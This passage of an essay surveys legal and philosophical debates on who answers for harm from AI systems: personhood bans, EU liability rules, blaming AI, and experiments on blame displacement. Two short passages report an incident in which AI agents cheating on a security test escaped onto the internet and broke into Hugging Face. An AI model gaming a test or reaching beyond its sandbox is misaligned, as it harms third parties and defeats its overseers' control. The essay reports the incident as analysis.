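The laws denying AI personhood do less for victims, since American courts have not treated AI systems as legal persons. Some of these laws were mainly a response to other worries. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts how the sponsor of Idaho's 2022 law warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. North Dakota's legislators dropped the ban from their bill and passed only a general definition of "person", though the state often appears on lists of those with a ban. Tennessee's law of April 2026, which the law firm Orrick includes in its tracker, excludes AI from the definition of "person".

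Other states have considered going further. LegiPlex's *Missouri Senate Bill SB859* (2026) describes a failed proposal to make developers and owners liable for harm from their systems and let courts reach parent companies, which would have addressed the problem of thinly funded subsidiaries. Oklahoma's House approved a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

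Supporters of these laws are thinking partly of the future. Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, fears that companies will claim their products are conscious to win legal protection for them. Tony Rost agrees that companies must not shift liability onto software, but objects that the state laws permanently settle an open scientific question. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), he proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. Legislators who care mainly about liability can avoid this dispute by following AB 316, which takes no position on what AI is but stops companies from using the software as an excuse.

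The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people more help. The dead woman's family would have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, but not that the developer was careless. Judges can order the developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that its claim is probably true. The developer would reply that fewer patients die when its system does the triage than when nurses do. The family could answer that people are entitled to expect triage software to recognise jaw pain as a possible sign of a heart attack.

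The directive does not normally apply to a hospital that only uses the software. The family would have to sue the hospital under national law and, in most countries, prove carelessness. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier by letting judges presume, in some circumstances, that a user's carelessness caused the system's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In Europe it may therefore be easier to sue the company that wrote the triage software than the hospital that forbade nurses to question it.

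### When the nearest worker takes the blame

A rule that some human must always be held to account can lead to blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

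One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Much of the commentary afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish doesn't deny those mistakes, but argues that automation helped to cause them. Crews who use the autopilot nearly all the time get little practice at flying by hand, and they tend to have to take over when flying is hardest.

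The triage nurse is in a similar position. If an inquiry insists on blaming a person, the nurse who was on duty is an easy target. The hospital would normally pay any damages, but the nurse could lose a job or a licence. Jurors may make the same kind of mistake. Some of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study shifted the software's share of the fault to the user.

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 72% of the 29 who answered agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman described the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations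 University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo thought that treating agents as autonomous might be fine when little is at stake. These are 29 people's opinions about a prediction that nobody has tested.

The panel's organisers recommended both naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. As SmarterArticles points out, it is much easier to put a name on a form than to govern the whole system, and courts and journalists will look for the name first.

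Some workers already face the result. The same article describes a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 Americans who use AI at work in healthcare, finance and management. In one arrangement, the software approves or refuses a loan and an employee has to explain the decision to the customer. Employees in this role often couldn't change the decision or fully explain it. One said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The researchers chose contrasting cases and interviewed only workers, so the study can't show how common the arrangement is.

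Workers may also lose credit when things go well. According to an article on AIhub, people continually correct automated systems before anything goes wrong, and the technology then gets the credit for being reliable. At a hospital where nurses are allowed to change the ranking, a low death rate might be partly their work. A regulator who compared only death rates would give the software all the credit, and might let the hospital employ fewer nurses.

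### Making liability follow control

Each party could instead be liable for what it had the power and information to change. The developer of the triage system controlled its training and testing, so it would be liable if the system missed a symptom and proper tests would have revealed that failure. The hospital would be liable for its instruction to nurses. A nurse who was not allowed to change the order would not be liable, but one who could change it, had time to look at the patient and ignored obvious distress would still be at fault.

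Companies could try to avoid this rule by giving workers control only on paper. A hospital might add an override button but allow nurses only twenty seconds per patient. A court should therefore look at how nurses use the button. If the system fatally misjudged 15 patients in a year and the nurses never overrode it, their control would look nominal. Evidence that the hospital disciplined nurses for disagreeing with the software would strengthen that conclusion. Staff at naviHealth reportedly risked such discipline.

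A group at Harvard University has proposed a version of this idea based on medieval English law about animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone can be held accountable for them:

| Type of system | Danger | Accountable owner? | Example | Who answers |
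|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses wrong legal advice | The organisation behind it |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Software that ranks emergency patients | Hospitals and manufacturers, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Usually nobody, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
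| Wolf | High | No | A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents | Perhaps nobody |

The scheme treats the triage system like a pit bull, which supports holding the hospital and the developer responsible for harm the system causes. To divide liability between them, a court would still have to examine what each controlled.

Farrar offers an incident from July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But OpenAI was running the test, so a rule that holds whoever controls an AI responsible could apply to it. Whoever keeps a dangerous animal should answer for letting it escape, even if they didn't expect it to. The rule fails when nobody can trace the keeper or when the keeper has no money. Medieval England had its wolves killed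 rather than looking for their owners.

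## The case for blaming AI systems themselves

If nobody can trace the owner of a harmful AI system, the system may be the only thing left to blame. Some philosophers think it can make sense to blame the system even when everyone knows who owns it. They may mean that such blame is useful, that an AI system can be blameworthy, or that the law should punish the system. These claims are independent. Scolding a toddler who pulls the cat's tail can do some good even if the toddler isn't blameworthy, and a guest who makes a cruel remark at dinner is blameworthy although no court should punish the remark.

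### What blame is for

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, defend the claim about usefulness. Their argument is:

1. Blame has several valuable functions.
2. If blame would still serve enough of those functions when people direct it at a certain kind of entity, they have some reason to blame entities of that kind.
3. Blame would still serve enough of them when people direct it at AI systems.
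4. People therefore have some reason to blame AI systems.

The argument covers only systems that have, in a minimal sense, beliefs and goals and can act on them. A program that merely ranks patients may not qualify. Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of the safety of pedestrians. They consider six functions that blaming the car might serve:

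| Function | How it might work with the car | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Blame would have to harm the car | Probably not, and they doubt that retribution is valuable anyway |
| Changing behaviour | Engineers reprogram the car after complaints, or it learns from them directly | Only if the car has a suitable feedback mechanism |
| Starting a moral conversation | People discuss the car's priorities with one another | Yes, even if the car cannot take part |
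| Protest | Pedestrians put it on record that their safety matters | Yes |
| Signalling | Onlookers show the victim and each other which norms they hold | Yes |
| Managing relationships | Passengers stop relying on the car | Yes |

Blame can work as conversation, protest or signalling because it often has an audience other than its target. People still condemn American slaveholders, who can no longer explain themselves or apologise, and doing so helps the living think about right and wrong. Altehenger and Menges even see some advantages in blaming a machine. A well-programmed one, for example, would not respond by blaming somebody else, as people often do.

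The last function gives the argument less support. Altehenger and Menges follow Scanlon, who thinks we can blame a ferry company after a fatal accident by ceasing to trust it and revoking its licence. They imagine a household program that starts searching for online bargains when it should be planning the staff's work, so its users replace it. But people replace broken boilers without blaming them, and the users could take the same objective attitude to their program.

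It is also unclear what blaming the software adds. In the triage case, protesting against the hospital would start the same conversation, and the hospital could reply. Altehenger and Menges answer that the people responsible may not be available when others need to respond. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects at once shows solidarity with the customers who have to wait, even though the robot's makers are not in the restaurant. This is a good reason for the diner to speak up, but a regulator usually acts later and can contact the company.

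Altehenger and Menges conclude only that there is a "pro tanto" reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. They accept that blaming an AI system may distract people from a guilty designer or company, and that people should then sometimes blame only the designer or company. They think that in other cases nobody else is at fault, or solidarity with the victim matters enough to justify the risk. Experiments are needed to find out how often blaming software protects companies.

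### Useful but mistaken

Blame can have good effects and still be a mistake. An employee may benefit from laughing at the boss's bad joke, but that doesn't make the joke funny. Similarly, if the triage system cannot be blameworthy, the daughter's resentment is unfitting even if it comforts her or alerts others.

Altehenger and Menges have two answers. They cite the philosopher Christian List, who sees no obstacle in principle to a future AI system meeting the conditions for moral responsibility. They also argue that, even if no system ever does, unfitting blame matters less when its target is a machine. The usual moral objection to blaming the innocent is that it hurts them unfairly, and blame probably doesn't hurt a machine.

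The second answer shows that the daughter does not wrong the software by resenting it. She may still be mistaken about it, and the mistake could matter to her. If she believes the software was callous towards her mother, she has misunderstood why her mother died.

### The two taxi drivers

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that people can be right to blame some AI systems. They use "blameworthy" in what philosophers call the attributability sense, in which an agent is blameworthy if its conduct justifies a negative judgment of its character and disapproval of what it did. Being blameworthy in this sense does not imply that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

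The argument starts with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis can't drive around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is also profit. It detects a man in the same position, calculates that running him over is most efficient, and does so. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life, it seems that Tesber must be too.

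Altehenger and colleagues use a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder to show that this indifference is more than a metaphor. The theory explains the quality of someone's will by their intrinsic desires, meaning what they desire for its own sake.

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is due to its lacking an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
2. AI systems can have intrinsic desires.
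3. Tesber desires profit and has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. Tesber ran the man over because it lacked that desire.
5. Tesber is therefore blameworthy.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what a desire is. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On another, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and designers can give a machine states with that function. On a third, to desire something intrinsically is to treat it as a reward in learning. Software trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards make the behaviour that led to them more likely, would then have intrinsic desires. Tesber could satisfy all three theories. A fourth theory defines desires as dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues leave open whether AI systems could have such desires.

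The fourth premise needs support because the absence of something does not always explain what happened. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, because rain could easily have come. The fact that aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth can't explain it, even though that would have saved the crops, because it was never a realistic possibility. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, and that it would then have stopped. Nobody could easily have given a dog such a desire, so their account probably does not make dogs blameworthy.

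On this account, Tesber is blameworthy partly because its designers could have built it differently. That is also a strong reason to blame the designers, which Altehenger and colleagues say their argument allows.

The argument applies to fewer accidents than it may seem to. Tesber detects the man and drives on, whereas the triage system failed to recognise a heart attack. Its mistake was more like a nurse misreading a symptom, which need not show indifference. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test may be a closer match for Tesber, since they pursued a goal in a way that harmed someone else.

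Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot can't be responsible for its conduct because people engineered its goals, much as a manipulator might implant goals in a human victim. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless even if a terrible childhood had made him so. His childhood might be a reason not to punish him, but it would not change what his conduct shows about him. The same would be true of Tesber, provided that a machine can be ruthless.

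### Can something that feels nothing understand a wrong?

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Véliz compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like human beings but have no conscious experience, and argues that zombies could not be moral agents either. On this view, an agent needs some experience of pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. An agent that feels nothing also values nothing, so it cannot act for moral reasons. Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot has no idea what aching arms feel like, so it does not help because the person is struggling. It is only carrying out an instruction.

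Véliz disagrees with Altehenger and colleagues about what it takes to care about something. Altehenger and colleagues think it is enough to have the right kind of goals, which a machine could have without feeling anything. Véliz thinks that an entity with no feelings has no desires and can show neither good nor ill will. Psychopaths are a difficult case for both sides. Véliz uses them to show that intelligence without moral emotions does not make someone a moral agent. Altehenger and colleagues cite philosophers who think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, and many people would call a remorseless killer cruel. But psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, so even if they are blameworthy, it does not follow that a machine with no feelings could be.

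Semler (2025) replies directly to Véliz in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that moral understanding does not require experience. A man can understand why discrimination against women at work is wrong without having been a woman. People also think it wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible merely because it has never felt pain.

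The man and the people who sympathise with octopuses have all felt some pain, and Véliz thinks some such experience is necessary. Semler accepts that her own examples do not rule this out. She also acknowledges that no entity yet has moral understanding without consciousness, and that philosophers who base responsibility on emotion will not be convinced. Chatbots can already explain why a harmful act is wrong, but people can still disagree about whether chatbots understand the explanation. On Semler's account, an agent must also be able to recognise moral reasons and change its conduct in response to them.

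### In defence of the objective attitude

Other philosophers defend taking Strawson's objective attitude to AI systems, even when people feel angry at them. One defence uses three kinds of responsibility that David Shoemaker distinguishes:

| Kind of responsibility | What people judge | Why current AI systems are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | They care about nothing, and any values they seem to have come from their makers |
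| Answerability | Judgment | They can supply technical explanations of their outputs but cannot justify them |
| Accountability | Regard for others | They cannot weigh other people's interests or appreciate that they have done wrong |

On this view, the triage system is exempt from blame, as a small child is. The daughter may still be angry at it, because people don't always stop feeling an emotion when they decide it makes no sense. The hospital could still make the system more informative, for instance by having it list the symptoms that most affected a patient's rank. This might help the family even though the system would not be justifying anything.

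Altehenger and colleagues directly dispute only what this defence says about character. Accepting their claim would not require anyone to resent a machine or demand an apology from it. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon suggest that disputes about responsibility gaps continue an older disagreement over how much weight the reactive attitudes should have in a theory of responsibility. If so, better information about how AI systems work will not settle these disputes on its own.

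### Crimes without a criminal

It might not make sense to punish a machine even if it is blameworthy. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, examines cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as buying illegal drugs, but prosecutors can't identify a human criminal behind it. Suppose a trading program learns to manipulate prices and crashes a market. Hundreds of people worked on the program, but prosecutors couldn't charge any of them, because none intended the manipulation or was careless enough to have committed a crime.

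Abbott and Sarch argue that a legislature could coherently make the program itself criminally liable. The law already punishes companies, partly by attributing their employees' states of mind to them, and some offences require no guilty mind at all, so the usual objection that software can't have a guilty mind may not be decisive. Punishing AI might also publicly condemn the harm and deter others. It would presumably deter people, since a bank that stood to lose a profitable program would have a reason to test it more carefully.

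Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that the law should not punish AI, because doing so could have significant drawbacks and would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability. A legislature might, for example, make it an offence to release a trading program without testing it for manipulation, or make the bank pay for the crash whether or not it was careless. Either would give the bank a reason to take care without anyone having to decide what the program intended.

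These alternatives are better than punishing the program. A company has managers who can understand a conviction and change how the company works, whereas a program has no managers of its own. If the penalty for a program's crime falls on its owner, the law could penalise the owner directly. Véliz calls the punishment of robots "mere staging" because they feel and value nothing. People often want machines punished anyway, but many of them also doubt it would achieve much.

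The alternatives do require investigators to find the people behind a system. An opinion article in Undark (2026) proposes an "answerability chain", a traceable path from what an AI agent did to the person who authorised it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would go further and stop talking about responsibility gaps. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which an agent exercises less control than it morally ought to have. In the trading case, a legislature that agreed with them would ask who should have been able to stop the program before the crash.

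### Electronic persons

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested electronic personhood for robots as a way to compensate victims, not to punish the robots. It listed this long-term option alongside others, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

The proposal did not depend on robots being conscious or blameworthy. List suggests a similar arrangement, in which assets, financial guarantees or insurance would back an AI system so that victims could collect compensation. But the term "electronic persons" led many people to think the Parliament wanted to give robots rights.

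In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to the European Parliament's proposal of legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that science fiction had distorted its view of them. They also rejected the existing models of legal personhood. Under the human model, robots might be able to claim human rights such as dignity or pay for their work. The company model requires humans to represent and direct the legal person, but the Parliament had proposed the status for robots that acted autonomously.

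The letter's point about human rights is weak, since a legislature can require an entity to pay damages without giving it a right to wages. The worry that companies would use such robots to avoid liability is more serious. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

### When victims cannot make sense of their anger

Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that victims make sense of an injury partly by adjusting their resentment as they learn more. Someone knocked down by a stranger may be furious, then forgive the stranger after learning that they had fainted. An AI system can disrupt this process. If a woman dies because of an AI triage system's error, her daughter may learn how the system works and still not know whether it is the kind of thing she can resent. That uncertainty may harm her further, on top of the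 loss of her mother.

Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, define "hermeneutic harm" as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. They compare it to the trauma that can follow a mugging. It differs from the satisfaction gap because a victim can suffer it without wanting anyone punished. It can also occur when the system works as intended and a human is clearly responsible.

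Much of the evidence for blaming AI systems comes from harms that involve no AI. Relatives of murder victims have described frustration when the justice system restricted what they could learn about an unsolved case. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid, told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." An AI system could plausibly leave people in a similar position, but these cases do not show how often that happens or how badly people suffer.

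Explanations can help if they suit the person who needs them. Rebera and colleagues imagine a bank that uses an AI system to refuse a small business a loan. When the owner asks why, the bank sends her a huge data file that she cannot open. Its IT staff then describe some of the system's weightings but can't say how particular parts of her application affected the decision, so she still doesn't know why the bank turned her down.

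Even a clear explanation may not be enough, because the victim also has to fit it into her view of the world. Rebera and colleagues add that, for this purpose, an account's coherence matters more than its truth. The risk is that a hospital might comfort the family with the story that an unpredictable machine made a tragic mistake, and never mention that the hospital had forbidden nurses to change the ranking. The family might find some peace, but the hospital would escape an inquiry.

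### What a regulator could do with each claim

If blaming AI is useful, regulators have to change very little. They can let patients and nurses complain about "the AI" in their own words and then investigate what led to the complaint. They don't have to correct a grieving relative who is angry at the software, but they should not close the case because people blame the software.

A regulator who thinks AI systems can be blameworthy should look at the goals behind a system's conduct. An inquiry into Tesber's killing could call the taxi ruthless, but it would also have to ask who made profit the taxi's only goal and why nobody gave it the goal of protecting life. Altehenger and colleagues say their view does not remove the need for incentives, deterrence and compensation schemes. Finding the taxi blameworthy should therefore not reduce what its company pays.

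Punishing AI would require new legislation, and Abbott and Sarch give good reasons not to pass it. A regulator with the right powers can already suspend a dangerous system or order its developer to retrain it. These measures are justified if they prevent further deaths, whether or not the system is guilty.

Rebera's argument gives regulators a reason to help victims understand what happened, even if everyone agrees who must pay. In the triage case, a regulator could require the hospital to meet the family within a few weeks and explain in plain language how the system ranked the patient, who told the nurses to follow the ranking, and whether anyone could have overruled it. If an investigation found that everyone had taken proper care, the hospital should tell the family so rather than blame the software.

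## Does blaming the AI let its makers off?

Several of the views described so far depend on whether blame for an AI system replaces blame for its makers, an effect called blame displacement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, includes blame displacement.

Blaming the AI displaces blame from its makers only if people blame the makers less than they otherwise would. Psychologists have tested whether this happens with short stories about AI harms. Their results conflict, partly because they measured blame in different ways.

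### Shared and separate scales

Suppose a researcher describes the death in the waiting room to two groups of people. One group reads a plain account, while in the other group's account the triage system has a name and a personality. The researcher could ask readers to divide 100 points of blame among the system, the developer and the hospital, or to rate each party separately from 0 to 6. These invented results show how much the choice matters:

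| Party | Shared points, plain account | Shared points, named system | Separate rating, plain account | Separate rating, named system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage system | 20 | 35 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Developer | 45 | 36 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Hospital | 35 | 29 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

When the system's share of the blame rises from 20 to 35 points, the developer and the hospital must lose 15 points between them. On the separate scales, readers of the second account blame all three more. Both halves of the table describe the same opinions, because each share is a party's rating divided by the total. But a researcher who used only shared points would report that the developer had benefited, even though readers blamed it more.

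A fixed total also produces negative correlations between the parties' shares, whatever people think about AI. If k parties divide the total and their shares vary by about the same amount, the average correlation between two shares must be −1/(k − 1), because otherwise the total would vary too. That is −1 for two parties, −0.5 for three and −0.33 for four.

Separate scales can mislead in the opposite direction. Some people give everyone high scores and others give everyone low ones, so blame for the AI and blame for the developer can be correlated even if nobody connects the two.

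Jurors who apply proportionate liability have to divide 100% of the fault, as on a shared scale. An agency considering whether to fine the developer can judge the developer's conduct on its own, which is closer to a separate rating.

### The hiring and emergency-room experiments

Lima and colleagues used separate scales in three studies with 1,153 participants altogether. In the first, 209 people read about Systemy, a technology firm whose AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. The rejection email gives no reason, says she lacks experience, or says the system rejected her because she is a woman.

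The second study, with 406 people, used a hospital scenario. Taylor arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and an AI system classifies her as non-critical. After eight hours she either sees a doctor and gets medication or has a heart attack and dies. The third study repeated this story with 538 people but varied whether Taylor was a woman or an African American person, and whether the symptoms pointed to a heart attack or kidney failure.

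Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its deployer (Systemy or the hospital) deserved, from 0 for none to 6 for extreme blame. The averages were:

| Study and the AI's explanation | AI | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, none | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Hiring, lack of experience | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| Hiring, gender | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| First hospital study, none | 3.62 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
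| First hospital study, no existing conditions | 3.04 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
| First hospital study, gender | 3.71 | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| Second hospital study, none | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| Second hospital study, no existing conditions | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| Second hospital study, gender or race | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

Only the discriminatory explanations made a reliable difference. Compared with no explanation, they raised blame for the developer by 0.7 to 1.7 points and blame for the deployer by less, while blame for the AI hardly changed. This suggests that people weren't using the AI as a scapegoat, since we would expect them to blame it more when its stated reason for turning a woman down was her sex.

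Explanations may matter more to people who have used the system themselves. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had participants sort pictures of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with an AI app, then read about someone poisoned because such an app had made a mistake. In the first of two experiments, people blamed the AI less if the app had explained its recommendations.

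In the studies by Lima and colleagues, deaths raised blame for every party. In the first hospital study, when the patient died instead of getting medication, average blame rose from 3.15 to 3.75 for the AI, from 4.16 to 4.63 for the developer and from 4.40 to 5.16 for the hospital. The second hospital study had a similar result. People evidently do not divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties.

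Lima and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings of the AI, and sorted the answers into four overlapping categories. They then estimated how each kind of answer went with blame for each party, holding the other kinds constant:

| What the participant wrote about | Participants | Blame for AI | Blame for developer | Blame for deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own role or guilt | 417 | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
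| Why machines cannot be blamed | 174 | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| The AI's makers or programming | 443 | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| Human oversight or the deployer's guilt | 194 | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

People who pointed to the AI's own role blamed it much more, and they also blamed its developer slightly more. Lima and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the fear that developers and deployers will escape blame. They suggest that some participants may treat the AI and its developer as one, or hold the developer responsible for the AI as they would a manager for a subordinate.

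But this result is a correlation. Lima and colleagues did not vary how much participants blamed the AI and measure the effect on blame for the developer. Participants who are quick to blame may have given both high blame scores. Participants also wrote their reasons after scoring the AI, so the reasons may only restate the score. The other rows are less reassuring. Participants who wrote about programming blamed the AI about a point less and the developer half a point more, so attention to the developer went with less blame for the AI. Participants who stressed oversight blamed the deployer more and the developer less.

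In the second hospital study, Lima and colleagues tried to make the AI seem more autonomous by telling some participants that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developers. This barely changed how autonomous people thought it was, so the study cannot show whether people blame an AI's maker less when the AI seems more autonomous.

Participants also rated how responsible each party was for ensuring that the decision was correct. Across the three studies, average ratings were between 2.7 and 3.3 for the AI and between 4.0 and 4.9 for developers and deployers, which suggests that even if people blame the software for a death, they mostly expect humans to prevent another.

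### An AI with a name and a dog

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used both kinds of scale and got different answers. In one study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They assigned the AI 8% on average. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind people saw in the AI was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 points less for the company.

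Much of this pattern arises because the shares have a fixed total. The six correlations between the four parties' shares were all negative and averaged −0.32, almost exactly what a fixed total would produce. But a fixed total does not explain why a larger share for the AI went mainly with a smaller share for the company. The AI's share had a correlation of −0.44 with the company's share and only −0.11 with the programmer's.

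Joo then tried to make people see a mind in the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay that either decided the order in which medical workers got COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Tay was described as "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked coffee and hiking and had a dog. Others read about an AI with no such description. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Average blame for the AI rose from 2.36 to 3.03 when it had a personality. Blame for the company rose from 5.63 to 6.04, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.83, so this is good evidence against any sizeable fall.

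In the last study, Joo again measured blame in percentages. The 101 participants read about a video company whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old. Some also read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. They assigned 10.2% of the blame to the AI and 23.2% to the company, compared with 5.8% and 29.5% among the other participants.

That fall is weak evidence. Joo used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, and found a 4.5% probability that chance alone would produce such a fall. A two-sided test would have given about 9%. Joo also had not predicted which party would benefit, and a chance fall is more likely to appear somewhere when there are several parties. The programmer's share rose by almost three points, though this could also be chance. A company often has to answer in court for its staff,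 and the combined share of the company, its AI management team and the programmer fell only from 83% to 79%.

Joo warns that the results depend on how one measures blame. But in a press release published by Scimex, Joo says that perceiving AI as human-like reduces "blame on human stakeholders". That claim is too strong, because only the percentage studies found a reduction, and only in blame on the company.

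### Does it matter who is the subject of the sentence?

Brookings wants officials to stop writing that software "decides". In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested this kind of wording on 122 students at the University of South Carolina. The students read that a chatbot called Dr. A.I. had recommended a home cold remedy that put several people in hospital and killed one. One version used Dr. A.I. as the subject of active verbs, saying that it "knew" things about its users and "made an error". The other presented it as a tool that a company had designed. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

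Petersen and Almor report that the active wording led students to hold the company less responsible, but the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording, at 72 compared with 69. The AI's average was about 50 in both versions. Many students chose 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages a crude summary, so the researchers relied on a model of the order of the ratings. The model also let the effect of wording vary with a student's experience of AI. Its figure for wording can therefore describe students at one level of experience rather than students in general, which may be why it differs in direction from the averages. Wording seems to have affected inexperienced and experienced students differently, but the active wording did not clearly reduce how responsible students held the company.

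A larger experiment found no effect of wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of news and explanation about either chatbots' underlying models or recommendation systems. According to the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understood how the models "think"; according to the other version, nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered short cases of harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

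The two versions had much the same effect on these rankings. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of no effect and some effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, and they found such evidence for the developer's responsibility with both technologies.

To check that a single session could change anyone's mind, they had another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers became more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety tests, but they did not change how responsible they thought developers or users were. Perhaps nothing people read in half an hour would have changed those rankings, so the experiment may be weak evidence about the effect of wording. The articles were also about AI in general. An official report with the words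 "the system decided she could wait" describes the very death that readers are judging, so its wording could have a greater effect.

### The study of home assistants

In *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*, Mello and colleagues had 430 people read six descriptions of a home assistant that did good and bad things and was very human-like, slightly human-like or not human-like at all. Participants blamed the more human-like assistants more. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI also attributed less to the company that created it. The correlation was −0.68, which is the strongest figure in favour of displacement.

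The correlation of −0.68 is large, but it compares people with one another, so it does not show that giving the assistant a human-like manner made anyone hold the company less responsible. Its meaning also depends on how participants gave their ratings. If they had to divide a fixed total among three parties, we would expect a correlation of about −0.5 from the arithmetic alone, and a stronger negative one with two parties. If they rated each party separately, the correlation would be the best evidence so far that people blame an AI's maker less when they blame the AI more. The researchers say participants gave "ratings of responsibility to multiple actors", which fits either method.

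In their other experiment, 309 people talked to a chatbot and trusted it more when its language was more human-like. This gives companies a motive to make their products seem human, whether or not doing so shifts blame. Mello and colleagues conclude that companies have a perverse incentive, since the same design could win customers' trust and deflect responsibility. The evidence that it wins trust is experimental and therefore much better than the evidence that it deflects responsibility.

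### Blame among several parties

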